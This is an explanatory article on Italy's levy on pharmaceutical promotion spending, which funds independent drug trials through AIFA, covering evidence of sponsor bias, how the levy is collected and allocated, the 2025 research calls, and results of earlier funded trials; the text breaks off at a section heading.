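# Levies on drug companies to fund independent clinical research

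## Why make drug companies pay for trials they do not control?

A levy on drug companies for independent clinical research is a payment that the law requires them to make to a common fund. A public body spends some or all of the money on studies of medicines, and the companies cannot direct it to particular projects. Italy has had such a levy since 2005, charged on what companies spend promoting their products. The trials are independent in that no company with a stake in the result controls the question, the data or the publication.

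The economist Tamar Oostrom cites estimates that industry funds 70% of drug trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average (Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*). Companies pay because they need the results to get a drug approved and then to sell it.

### How a trial runs, and where the sponsor decides

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants at random to get either the drug or a comparator, which may be another drug, a placebo (a dummy treatment) or nothing extra. Random assignment allows researchers to attribute a later difference between the groups to the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who got which treatment.

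A new drug goes through three phases of increasingly large human trials before a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to approve it. The regulator relies mainly on what are called pivotal trials. After approval, companies run phase IV trials, partly to check safety and partly to give sales representatives something to cite. Oostrom mentions one that Merck ran on its painkiller Vioxx. Merck's chief scientist classed the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

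Every trial has a sponsor. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols (the plans that trials follow), defines the sponsor as whoever takes overall responsibility for starting and managing the trial, whether or not they fund it. A company that initiates a trial is normally its sponsor and usually controls it too, often through a contract with the investigators. This is consistent with the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), which covers trials that companies submit to regulators and lists trial design, choice of investigators, data and reports among the sponsor's responsibilities.

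Choosing a trial's question is largely a matter of choosing what to compare the drug with. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than what doctors already prescribe. In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) examined 200 recent late-phase trials from leading general medical journals, all with full industry funding and at least one academic author. In 94 of them, the only comparator was a placebo or no additional treatment. The funder helped design 183 of the 200 trials. Of the 80 lead academic authors who answered a survey, 29 reported that academics had the final say on design. One wrote that the company generally listened but did not need the steering committee's approval for the protocol. In *Shining a light on industry collaboration* (2018), Rasmussen and Lundh, two of the study's researchers, describe colleagues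 who took industry money and then found that the funder ran every research meeting and, in effect, made the decisions.

A sponsor can also bias a trial through the doses it chooses for its own drug and its rival. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviewed company-funded trials of newer antipsychotics for schizophrenia. Studies from the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement disorders without extra benefit. Trials by its own maker used 2 to 6 mg, while competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, in some cases allowing up to 12 mg. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg.

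Entry rules can also bias a trial against an older drug if they admit patients whom that drug has already failed to help. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when companies began comparing several newer drugs with it, and the trial reports seldom made clear whether the companies had excluded such patients.

The sponsor also chooses what the trial measures, called the outcome. A surrogate outcome is a quick measurement, such as a cholesterol level, that stands in for something patients care about, such as a heart attack. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007) examined 192 drug comparisons involving statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs), and 189 of them reported only surrogates. But just half of those trials disclosed industry money, so researchers across the field may rely on surrogates, whoever funds the trial.

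While a trial runs, a steering committee takes the executive decisions and a data monitoring committee reviews results as they come in. The sponsor's control at this stage depends on how independent those committees are. Oostrom, citing interviews with trial managers, lists premature stopping and interference with randomisation or enrolment as ways a conflict of interest can affect a trial. A trial that stops early during a lucky run tends to overstate the drug's benefit.

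Analysis is the stage where academics are most often absent. Rasmussen and colleagues examined 200 trials and found that the funder took part in analysing the data in 146, while academic authors did so in only 79. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) found that company analysts alone had handled the data in 125 of 600 highly cited trials. Analysts have considerable latitude. For example, some antipsychotic trials aimed only to show "non-inferiority", which means that a drug is at most a chosen margin worse than its rival. Heres and colleagues found margins so generous that a drug could pass with little more than 60% of its rival's effect.

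Finally, sponsors and other groups have restricted whether and how trial results are published, sometimes through side agreements that the protocol does not fully describe. In 82 company-sponsored trials of monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made protein drugs), about 71% of funders kept the data and publishing rights, according to *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* (2024). Open conflict seems uncommon. Of the 80 academics who answered the survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, three reported that the funder had delayed publication, nine reported disagreements, and most found the collaboration beneficial. But the other 120 lead authors surveyed did not respond.

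### Tilted answers and unasked questions

When drug companies control trials, the results may be biased in the sponsor's favour, and some questions may never be studied because no company would gain from the answers. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the other.

Some research questions go unasked because companies have little to gain from answering them. Once a drug's patent has expired, any manufacturer can sell it, so a firm that paid for a new trial would share the benefit with its competitors. A company that sells a twelve-month course of treatment has no financial reason to test whether six months would be enough. Treatments for rare diseases have few buyers. A firm whose drug is already selling can avoid the risk of comparing it directly with a rival drug.

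Evidence on this side is thinner, partly because a trial that never took place leaves no record. Registries do show what companies prefer to study. *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics* found that, among trials registered in Australia and New Zealand in 2017, those with industry involvement were less likely than others to use an active comparator, and less likely to be about prevention, diagnosis or education. Oostrom's data show that companies lose interest as a drug ages. Manufacturers test most drugs themselves before approval, are involved in about half of the tests over the next two decades, and are involved in almost none after thirty years. These findings don't show how many questions went unanswered, since public funders may have paid for trials on some of those that companies neglected.

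Direct comparisons between rival drugs fall under both headings. Companies do pay for them when the market is valuable enough. They sponsored 33 of the 42 antipsychotic comparisons that Heres and colleagues found. The problem with company-sponsored comparisons lies in the answers they produce.

### Do sponsors get the answers they want?

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review by Cochrane, a network that pools health research. The latest update, published by Andreas Lundh and colleagues in 2017, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The industry studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 of every 100 other studies reported such results, about 64 of every 100 industry studies would. The industry studies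 also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

Cruder counts give more striking figures. *Randomised trials in context* (2015) includes a count by Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl of 546 registered drug trials. Outcomes were favourable in 85% of the industry-sponsored trials and 50% of the government-sponsored ones. Siena and colleagues found that 89% of highly cited industry-funded trials (364 of 409) favoured the sponsor's treatment.

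These figures alone don't show bias. A company drops weak candidates early and spends its money on drugs it expects to work, so its trials should succeed more often than a public body's trials of doubtful treatments. Companies may also run better trials. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and industry studies did better on blinding. Heres and colleagues, who were critical of the companies, still praised their central randomisation, data management and regular audits, and noted that independent trials were often too small to detect a difference. The nine independent trials in their sample had between nine and 113 patients per group.

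The antipsychotic study was an early attempt to answer the objection that sponsors' drugs win trials because they are better. Heres and colleagues masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded comparisons, and two physicians who did not know the sponsor judged which drug did better. They picked the sponsor's drug in 27 of the 30. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid, and two drugs cannot each be better than the other. The sample was small, however, and consisted of abstracts, some from conference posters. Heres and colleagues called their list of possible causes speculative and thought most of the biases were subtle rather than deliberate.

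### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom used that idea to produce an estimate from 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 treatment arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment). An arm counts as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, supplied the data through its website or appeared in an author's disclosures. Oostrom compared results for the same drug, tested against the same comparator, with and without sponsorship.

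The antidepressant paroxetine shows how this works. The table gives the share of patients whose depression score at least halved.

| Trials of paroxetine against placebo | Paroxetine | Placebo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The difference between the two gaps, 14 percentage points, is the sponsorship effect for this pair. To combine all the pairs, Oostrom fits a regression of roughly this form:

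reported efficacy = α + β × sponsored + (a fixed term for each drug in each pair) + controls + error

Here "sponsored" is 1 for an arm whose drug's maker was involved in the trial and 0 otherwise. Efficacy is usually measured against the placebo arm or, if there is none, against the least effective arm. The fixed term accounts for how good a drug is and how strong the drug it is compared with is, so β measures the difference associated with sponsorship. Oostrom estimates β at 0.17 standard deviations. The average efficacy is 0.35, so a drug looks about 49% more effective when its maker is involved. It is also 28 percentage points more likely to rank as the most effective in its trial, on a base of 39%.

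Oostrom's method deals with the "better drugs" reply about as well as anything short of an experiment could. Oostrom finds that companies do back more effective drugs, as the reply claims, and that they also pick weaker comparators. The method removes both effects, and the gap remains. In one respect, the remaining gap understates what sponsors can do, because picking a weak comparator is itself a way to tilt a trial's result.

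The reply that companies run better trials is harder to dismiss, although one result counts against it. If better trials explained the larger effects that companies report, the gap should shrink when companies are on both sides of the comparison. Oostrom instead finds a gap of 83% of average efficacy when industry-funded trials are compared with each other, and 39% when they are compared with trials that had no company involved. Adjusting for length, dose, enrolment and the patients' age, sex and initial severity barely changes the estimate, but features that the reports leave out, such as how closely staff monitored patients, might change it.

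The estimate has other limits. It comes mostly from antidepressant trials, and the effect for antipsychotics alone is not statistically significant. Weighting trials by their number of patients cuts the estimate to 0.10. The comparison only covers drugs that different parties have tested, which in practice means older ones. The figure may not apply to other fields of medicine, because psychiatric trials rely on an observer's rating of the patient, which leaves more room for judgement than a laboratory test.

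The gap seems to come mostly from trials whose results are never published. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom could find results for 23%. If three trials are missing for every one in the sample, and the missing trials resemble the few unpublished ones whose results did surface, including them would reduce the sponsorship effect by about 90%. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and the margins of error are wide. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients, though other rules and habits were changing in the same years.

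### Is it the money or the control?

Some comparisons of similar trials find no clear difference in results between commercially funded trials and others. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that had compared commercially funded trials with other trials of the same question, covering 2,725 trials in all. The overall ratio of odds ratios was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06). A ratio below 1 means that the commercial trials reported larger benefits, but this result is also compatible with no effect.

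Splitting the studies by what they had examined changed the result. In studies that looked only at who had paid for the trial, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). In studies that looked at whether the funder could have influenced the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning that trials with a high risk of influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12% on average. On this evidence, the harm comes from the funder's control over the trial, and funding without control may be fairly harmless.

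I wouldn't call that settled, because a larger project by some of the same researchers points to the opposite conclusion about money.

In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues assembled data on 4,936 trials for the COMFIT study. Their preliminary estimate for any commercial funding, based on about a fifth of that data, was a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). In cardiovascular medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (2023) gives a ratio of 1.01, but only 12% of its trials had no industry funding, which leaves few for comparison.

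### What a levy changes

If most of the harm comes from companies controlling the trials they fund, the obvious remedy is to make them pay for trials that others control. Companies rarely give up control voluntarily. Rasmussen and colleagues examined 200 industry-funded trials and found that academics ran only eight without the funder or its contractors. In four of those eight, the lead academic had other financial ties to the funder.

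A levy legally separates paying for a trial from controlling it. Because payment is compulsory, a firm cannot punish researchers by withdrawing it. Rasmussen and colleagues cite academics who reported that, after they published negative results or harms, a company threatened never to fund their institution again. Because the money is pooled, it is also not tied to any one product. A public body can then choose the question and pay a separate team to answer it, and the firms that paid have no say over the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

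General taxation could fund equally independent trials, because independence depends on who controls the study. The case for charging the industry is partly about revenue and partly about fairness. Companies earn money from medicines whose best use nobody has established, and patients and health services bear the consequences of not knowing.

A levy directly addresses the problem of questions that companies don't study. It can fund a trial of an old drug or a shorter course of treatment because nobody needs to profit from the result. It affects biased results only indirectly, because companies still design, analyse and publish their own trials, including the pivotal ones, unless a government also takes control of those. An independent trial can recheck a company's claim, but only one comparison at a time. If Oostrom is right that unpublished trials account for most of the bias, rules that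 force companies to register trials and report every result would reduce it more directly, and probably at less cost. Those rules would not, however, produce the trials that no company wants to start.

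## How does Italy collect the money and choose the trials?

Italy created the levy and the agency that spends it, the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), in Article 48 of Law 326, which parliament passed in November 2003. AIFA, set up from 1 January 2004, regulates medicines, negotiates their prices with manufacturers and runs the research fund. Article 48's title translates as "Ceiling on spending for pharmaceutical care", and three of its 35 paragraphs cover the levy (Ministero della Salute, *Legge 326 del 2003*, 2003).

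### From €100 of promotion to 74 cents of research

Under paragraph 17, each drug company declares its total spending on promotion in the previous year to AIFA by 30 April, broken down by type of cost. Under paragraph 18, it subtracts the cost of the staff who work on promotion and pays 5% of the remainder by the same date. The procedure involves little more than sending an email. In *Self-certification and 7% contribution* (2025), AIFA gave companies a certified email address and told them to put their name and company code in the subject line.

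Paragraph 19 assigns half of the 5% to a national fund that buys medicines for patients of the public health service and does not pay for research. The fund covers orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases, and drugs not yet on the market that show promise for serious illnesses. The other half pays for four programmes at AIFA: an independent drug information centre, safety monitoring with the regions, research on the use of medicines, and a residual category for further work on information, safety, research and staff training.

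The law gives some priority to trials that compare drugs with one another to establish added therapeutic value. It also names orphan and life-saving drugs. AIFA can distribute the money through calls, public competitions for researchers in hospitals, universities and regional bodies. The law's current wording, which AIFA (2026) quotes in a decision about one of its calls, adds trials of medicines for unapproved uses. Regions and national scientific societies can request these trials.

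Companies have paid a further 2% since 2022 under the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 10 novembre 2021, n. 175* (2021), a law on rare diseases, which brings the total to 7%. The additional money can fund laboratory and clinical studies of rare diseases, patient registers, safety surveillance of orphan drugs, the development of orphan drugs from blood plasma, and screening tests for newborns. Only some of these activities are clinical trials.

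A company that declares €100 of promotional spending, excluding staff costs, pays €7. Of the original €5, €2.50 buys medicines for patients and €2.50 goes to AIFA's programmes. The extra €2 goes to rare-disease work. The law doesn't fix how the four programmes share their €2.50, so AIFA's board decides. The table shows the split for 2025, from AIFA's *Revisione del Budget 2025* (2025).

| Where the money goes | Per €100 declared | Total for 2025 |
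|---|---|---|
| Orphan and not-yet-marketed drugs for patients | €2.50 | €16.96 million |
| Drug information | €0.15 | €1.00 million |
| Safety monitoring | €0.29 | €2.00 million |
| Independent research | €0.74 | €5.00 million |
| Other activities, including AIFA staff and training | €1.32 | €8.96 million |
| Rare-disease work (the extra 2%) | €2.00 | €13.56 million |
| Total | €7.00 | €47.48 million |

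The totals are what AIFA had collected by July 2025. Dividing €47.48 million by 7% gives declared promotional spending of about €678 million, and the middle column is based on that figure. The 2021 law does not repeat the exclusion of staff costs, but AIFA applies it to the whole 7%. The receipts from the 5% and the 2% imply the same declared total.

Independent research outside the rare-disease programme therefore got about 15% of the original 5% levy. The "other activities" category got nearly twice as much. It pays for 60 AIFA employees, part of the cost of others, press reviews, journal subscriptions, medical databases and conference attendance. The 2003 law ordered an independent information centre, but AIFA acknowledges in a footnote that none currently operates and that several of its offices share the work.

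In its decision on the call, AIFA cites a board resolution of 12 February 2025 that assigned research 50% of the available levy money. The €5 million in the budget is a much smaller share, less than 30% even of the half that funds AIFA's programmes. Neither document explains the difference.

### What comes in and what goes out

The €5 million went into a much larger balance. AIFA started 2025 with €43.6 million in uncommitted research money and expected to end the year with €47.9 million. The board planned to use about €20 million of this for a single call for proposals.

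Payments to researchers are small by comparison. AIFA recorded contributions to independent research of €3.5 million in 2022 and €4.6 million in 2023 (*Costi contabilizzati 2023*, 2024), then €6.4 million in 2024 and €3.9 million in 2025 (*Costi contabilizzati 2025*, 2026). The average, €4.6 million a year, is slightly less than the board added in 2025, so the balance won't fall much unless AIFA opens a large call. The 2003 law obliges companies to pay every April but sets no timetable for calls. In an AIFA press release (2025), the agency's president, Robert Nisticò, argued for holding one every year so that researchers can plan.

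The €47.5 million is what companies paid, but AIFA's annual accounts show a smaller number. The *Bilancio di esercizio e nota integrativa al 31/12/2025* (2026) lists "contributions from private parties" of €31.6 million for 2025 and €32.7 million for 2024. These figures are lower because AIFA counts money with a fixed purpose as income only in the year in which it books the matching cost, and carries the rest forward.

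### Is promotion a good thing to charge?

A charge on promotion is plausible because the companies that spend the most on influencing prescribing also contribute the most to the evidence doctors can use to check their claims. A manufacturer of an old generic drug that spends nothing on marketing pays nothing. Unlike a levy on total spending, the charge also doesn't make a company's own research more expensive.

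The levy may also discourage promotion slightly, since each additional euro spent on promotion costs a company seven cents more. The real cost is probably lower, because companies likely deduct the levy from their taxable profits. That would explain why the 2021 law sets money aside to cover the revenue the state expected to lose because of the extra 2%, which was €5.75 million for 2023 and €3.29 million a year from 2024. The expected annual loss from 2024 is about a quarter of what the extra 2% raised in 2025, so taxpayers seem to bear part of a charge nominally paid by industry.

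The law's weakness is that it lets companies declare their own promotional spending, and they save seven cents for every euro they leave out. If they all understated their spending by 10%, the fund would lose about €4.7 million a year, almost as much as the board gave to independent research in 2025. The three paragraphs on the levy in the 2003 text provide for no audit or penalty. However, AIFA could check part of each declaration against its own records, because it receives a breakdown by type of cost and separately authorises medical congresses and conferences, for which it charges fees.

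Excluding staff costs leaves a bigger gap, because visits from sales representatives are among the main ways of promoting a drug to doctors. For example, a company that spends €10 million on promotion, including €6 million on sales staff, pays 7% of the remaining €4 million. That is €280,000, or 2.8% of its total promotional spending. If it moves another €1 million from conferences to salaries, its payment falls to €210,000, even though its total promotional spending is unchanged. Article 48 contains no explanation for the exclusion. Under the current wording, the levy also covers only promotion aimed at doctors, other health workers and pharmacists, so a company pays nothing on advertising to the general public.

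The fund shrinks when companies spend less on promotion, even if just as many questions about medicines remain unanswered. This has not been a problem lately. AIFA forecast €44.8 million for 2025, based on the previous year's figure, and received about 6% more. But the fund would shrink if companies shifted towards marketing that relies on employees, which the rules allow.

AIFA also has a financial incentive not to recommend tighter limits on promotion, although its duties under Article 48 include advising the government on how to regulate it. If the government adopted such limits, the agency would lose some of the money that pays its staff. The incentive looks weak, because the category that covers staff and training received about €9 million, while the agency's revised budget for 2025 was €166 million.

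A levy on sales would avoid most of these difficulties, since a company's sales are easier to verify than its marketing spending and harder to relabel. But it would also charge companies that do no marketing, so it would no longer link promotion to the evidence that corrects it.

### Who can apply, and for what

AIFA's board chooses the topics and the amount for each call, within the purposes listed in the law. On 5 March 2025 it approved a €20 million call on antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine. Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them. Precision medicine means choosing a treatment according to a patient's genes or other individual characteristics.

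AIFA's rules for this call (AIFA, 2025) list 13 lines of research. Seven concern antimicrobial resistance, including finding better uses for existing antimicrobials, testing new combinations, and using rapid diagnostic tests to choose a drug. The other six include genetic testing to improve a drug's safety, treatments for cancers with particular mutations, and "deprescribing", which means withdrawing drugs from patients who take many.

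Antibiotic resistance suits the fund's purpose well, because many antibiotics are off patent and using them more sparingly doesn't increase a manufacturer's sales. The case for precision medicine is mixed. No company would pay to find out which patients could stop taking its drug, but companies do have a commercial reason to test their patented cancer drugs. None of the 13 lines is specifically for direct comparisons between rival drugs, the type of trial the 2003 law prioritizes. Researchers could still propose one, for instance as a study of the best way to use existing antibiotics.

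Applicants must meet the requirements for non-commercial trials in a health ministry decree of 30 November 2021. The institution must be a public body, a foundation, a non-profit association or scientific society, or a research hospital. Neither the institution nor any other hospital in the trial may hold the marketing authorisation for the drug being tested. They also may not share economic interests, including through patents, with the company that holds it.

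A single doctor, the principal investigator, submits the proposal and takes on the responsibilities of an investigator who is also the sponsor under Italian rules. This doctor therefore controls the trial, and may not hold the drug's patent or marketing authorisation or share an economic interest with its manufacturer. The investigator must also file a public declaration of interests, have a job that will last as long as the study, and have no other AIFA-funded trial in progress.

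The call's conflict rules do not define an economic interest, so it is unclear whether past lecture or consultancy fees would count. Doctors who lead the trial at other hospitals submit a CV but no declaration of interests. The bans concern the maker of "the drug under trial", and the call does not specify whether that includes the comparator. It should, because a researcher with ties to the comparator's maker could bias the result in the comparator's favour.

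The call is open only to drug trials, from phase II to phase IV, that measure both efficacy and safety. The lead hospital must be Italian, and in an international study AIFA pays only for the Italian part. Applicants have to justify the number of patients and show that they can recruit them, partly by reporting how many similar patients each hospital treated in the previous year. They may not repeat a study that AIFA funded in its calls of 2016, 2017, 2018 or 2023.

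AIFA pays at most €1 million per trial, and each trial, including follow-up, must finish within 36 months of its authorisation. Trials in public hospitals cost less than the $35 million average that Oostrom cites for late-stage trials, partly because the staff and many of the medicines are already there. But €1 million will rarely pay for a trial large enough to detect a small difference between two effective drugs. The time limit rules out questions about what happens to patients after five or ten years, and may also lead researchers to use surrogate outcomes.

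AIFA agrees to pay all the costs of organising and running a study, up to the €1 million limit. If the health service does not already pay for the drug being tested, applicants may seek other funding. Public bodies and non-profit associations can contribute to any part of the budget, and private funders can pay for the study drugs. The investigator must report any such funding that arrives after the application. AIFA then checks whether it is acceptable and reduces its grant by the same amount.

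### How AIFA ranks the proposals

Proposals go first to AIFA's Independent Research Office, which checks them against the formal requirements. It excludes any that arrived late, exceed the budget or duration limits, or break the rules on conflicts of interest. A commission of experts then scores the rest from 1 to 9 on each of five criteria:

- novelty and originality
- scientific quality and methods
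- infrastructure and feasibility
- value, transferability and impact on the health service
- the merits of the investigator and the research group

A proposal needs at least 25 of a possible 45 points to enter the ranking. The call sets no minimum for any single criterion, so a proposal could pass with 1 point, the lowest possible mark, for its value to the health service if it scored 7 on each of the other four criteria. When two proposals tie, the one with the better score for novelty ranks higher. If they also tie on novelty, the score for impact on the health service decides.

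Novelty is an odd criterion to put first, because one of the most useful things an independent fund can do is repeat a company's comparison to see whether the result holds up when someone else runs the trial. Such a study is deliberately unoriginal. A trial that checks whether doctors can safely give an old drug for a shorter time is also unoriginal if researchers elsewhere have already asked the question. Ordinary research funders have good reason to reward originality, but doing so here works against part of the law's purpose.

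The commission also reviews each budget, and AIFA can demand a reduction. The board then approves the final ranking, and AIFA publishes it. Money left over from the call stays available for later calls on independent research.

The winners must sign a contract before they can apply to AIFA, in its separate role as regulator, for permission to run the trial. AIFA can cancel the grant if the investigator misses the deadline for that application, fails to get permission, sends progress reports late or does not finish on time. It can also inspect the hospital and recover money that the researchers did not spend on the study.

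The call leaves the schedule of payments to the contract. It does not list failure to publish among the grounds for cancelling a grant, although the contract may do so. An independent trial whose results are never made public leaves the same gap in the evidence as an unpublished company trial, even if nobody had a motive to hide the results.

### The two calls of 2025

AIFA's other call that year was its first to deal only with rare diseases. The extra 2% paid for it, and AIFA (2025) gave the budget as €17.8 million. The call invited laboratory and clinical studies of treatments for rare diseases, including new uses for existing drugs, and studies of orphan drugs made from blood plasma. Researchers could apply from 9 June to 23 July 2025 (AIFA, *The 2025 Independent Research Call on rare diseases is online*, 2025).

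Applicants submitted 100 proposals, including 41 from hospitals and other health-care bodies, 20 from universities and 18 from research hospitals, according to a count AIFA published two days after the deadline. On 15 June 2026, almost 11 months after the deadline, AIFA (2026) announced 19 winners, which will share €17,554,208. That is an average of about €924,000 per project and uses nearly all of the budget. Some of the money will go to laboratory work, so the number of new clinical trials may be well below 19.

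The call on resistance and precision medicine has moved more slowly.

| Step | Rare diseases | Resistance and precision medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €17.8 million | €20 million |
| Source of the money | Extra 2% | Original 5% |
| Applications open | 9 June 2025 | 15 September 2025 |
| Deadline | 23 July 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Proposals | 100 | 107 |
| AIFA appoints the evaluators | 4 December 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
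| Ranking | 15 June 2026 | None found by early December 2026 |

AIFA (2025) reported ten days after the deadline that 32 of the 107 proposals concerned resistance and 75 concerned precision medicine. If every winner asked for the maximum of €1 million, AIFA could fund 20 proposals, or fewer than one in five. AIFA was still checking the applications against the formal requirements in mid-June 2026, and it named the commission six weeks later.

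That commission had just judged the rare-disease proposals. In its decision, AIFA reasoned that the members had suitable expertise, the tasks were the same and reappointing them would save resources. The members receive travel expenses but no fee. Of the 19 members, 12 work for AIFA, including one posted to the European Medicines Agency. Another five come from the Istituto Superiore di Sanità, Italy's national public health institute. One works for the European agency and one for a university.

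A commission of public officials has some advantages. AIFA selected the members on the basis of their CVs and declarations of interests, and officials are less likely than prominent clinicians to earn fees from drug companies. Officials at a medicines regulator also read trial protocols as part of their job. But the same 19 people have to assess proposals on rare genetic disorders, resistant infections, tumour genetics and psychiatric drugs, whereas in the usual kind of peer review each proposal is judged by researchers from the relevant field. AIFA's employees hold 12 of the 19 seats, so they could outvote everyone else.

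### Who could still influence the choice?

Article 48 gives companies no right to direct their payments to a project, no seat on AIFA's board and no part in the scoring. They still have some influence through the supply of medicines, because the call allows private money to pay for study drugs and does not exclude the manufacturer as a source. This hardly matters for a cheap antibiotic, but a new targeted cancer drug may cost so much that, unless the health service already pays for it, a trial with a €1 million budget depends on the manufacturer's help. The company can then support the trials it expects to go well and decline the others. AIFA can refuse a contribution it finds unsuitable, but it cannot make a company offer one.

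A company can also become involved later. The 2021 decree on non-commercial trials governs the transfer of their data and results to companies that want to use them in an application for approval. There is good reason to allow this, because if a public trial finds a new use for an old drug, someone has to apply for approval before the use can appear on the label. But a hospital may then gain from a result that a manufacturer wants to acquire, even though nobody involved had a financial interest in the drug when the trial began.

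Ministers have more influence over topics than over individual projects. The health minister appoints AIFA's leadership by decree. According to AIFA's *CdR relazione bilancio esercizio 2022*, a recent reform gave the board a president and four other members. The health minister and the economy minister each choose one of the four, and the conference of national and regional governments chooses two. The ministry also sets objectives for the agency in a three-year agreement. A government could easily add a particular disease to the list of topics if it wanted more research on it. Parliament did this openly in 2021, when it reserved the extra 2% for rare diseases. To favour a particular hospital or research group, a minister would have to work through the board, which approves the final ranking. Any departure from the commission's scores would be hard to explain once AIFA published the ranking.

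AIFA has most of the discretion. Its board sets the topics, its staff screen the proposals and hold most of the seats on the commission, and its board approves the result. As regulator, it then decides whether the trial may go ahead. It also has a stake in what the trials find, because Article 48 makes it responsible for negotiating the prices of medicines the health service pays for.

The trials' results can affect drug prices quite directly. Under the 2003 text, a new drug that offered a therapeutic advantage could earn a higher price. One that offered none could be reimbursed only if it cost no more than the cheapest drug in its class. The levy's comparative trials are also meant to measure therapeutic advantage, so an unfavourable result would strengthen AIFA's position against the manufacturer. In the rules of the €20 million call, AIFA lists possible effects on its own regulatory work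 among the reasons for funding a study.

This interest probably directs money to the right places much of the time. Shorter treatments, cheaper alternatives and deprescribing would save the health service money, and companies have no reason to study them. The interest becomes a problem when research could make the health service spend more. A trial showing that an expensive drug works in a second disease would help patients but increase the spending that AIFA has to contain. The agency might also be reluctant to retest a drug that it approved for reimbursement a few years earlier. Nothing in the documents on the 2025 calls suggests that AIFA turned down a proposal for either reason, but the published ranking would not show this because it lists only the proposals that reached the pass mark. There would also be no record of a topic that the board never put into a call.

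## What did the Italian trials find?

AIFA's calls of 2005 to 2007 reserved money for rare diseases, and the resulting studies are the easiest to trace. Traversa, Masiero and colleagues (2016), in *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, followed these studies for up to nine years. They picked out four whose findings might radically change patients' prospects or show that one treatment was far better than another. These are the programme's best results, so they show what a levy can achieve but not what it usually achieves. They also classified the studies by the investigators' own conclusions, and investigators tend to judge their own findings favourably.

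### Getting more out of existing treatments

Polycythaemia vera is a slow-growing blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many red cells. The blood thickens and clots more easily, which can cause heart attacks and strokes. Doctors reduce the number of red cells by drawing blood and giving drugs. They monitor the haematocrit, the share of the blood's volume that red cells take up, but they were unsure how low it should be. Companies had little reason to find out, because doctors could reach whatever target was found with treatments they already had.

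A team coordinated by Tiziano Barbui randomly assigned 365 patients to a haematocrit target below 45% or one of 45 to 50%. Major clots and deaths from cardiovascular causes occurred at almost four times the rate in the group with the higher target (hazard ratio 3.91, 95% confidence interval 1.45 to 10.53). An interval that wide implies only about two dozen events, so the true ratio could be well below 4. But even at the bottom of the range, the rate would be 45% higher with the higher target.

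Another trial compared two drug combinations for preparing patients with acute myeloid leukaemia for a transplant of blood stem cells. The drugs destroy the patient's own bone marrow, and the standard pair, busulfan and cyclophosphamide, is itself dangerous. Rambaldi and colleagues randomised 252 patients aged 40 to 65 to that pair or to busulfan with fludarabine. All three drugs had been in use for years, so no manufacturer had much to gain from the comparison.

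After a year, 17.2% of the patients on the standard pair had died without a relapse, compared with 7.9% of those on the alternative (p = 0.026). That is about one fewer such death for every 11 patients treated. The investigators found no difference in serious side effects and concluded that the fludarabine combination should be standard for older patients. This measure leaves out deaths after the leukaemia returned, so a gentler treatment could do well on it while controlling the cancer less effectively. Traversa and colleagues do not give figures for relapse or overall survival.

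Research on old drugs can also take a long time. In 2006 AIFA funded a trial in juvenile dermatomyositis, a childhood disease that inflames the muscles and skin. The results appeared in the *Lancet* about ten years later, just after Traversa and colleagues stopped counting publications. Children who took the steroid prednisone with either ciclosporin or methotrexate, two established drugs that suppress the immune system, did better than those who took prednisone alone.

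A smaller and weaker study had the clearest effect on policy. Some people with hepatitis C develop mixed cryoglobulinaemia, in which abnormal antibodies clump together in the cold and damage small blood vessels. Doctors sometimes treat it with rituximab, which destroys the immune cells that develop into antibody-producing cells. A manufacturer has little to gain from showing that patients need less of its drug. Visentini and colleagues used AIFA's money to test a low dose at several hospitals, in patients whose disease had resisted other treatment. AIFA then decided that the health service could provide this dose to everyone with the condition.

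This is the only regulatory decision that Traversa and colleagues trace directly to one of the funded studies. The study was a phase II trial with no comparison group, so it could not show whether the low dose worked as well as the usual one or how many patients would have improved anyway. AIFA was also judging evidence it had paid for. Still, the decision committed the health service to pay for an additional use of a drug, which is some evidence against the worry that AIFA only welcomes research that saves it money.

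### A gene therapy that found a buyer

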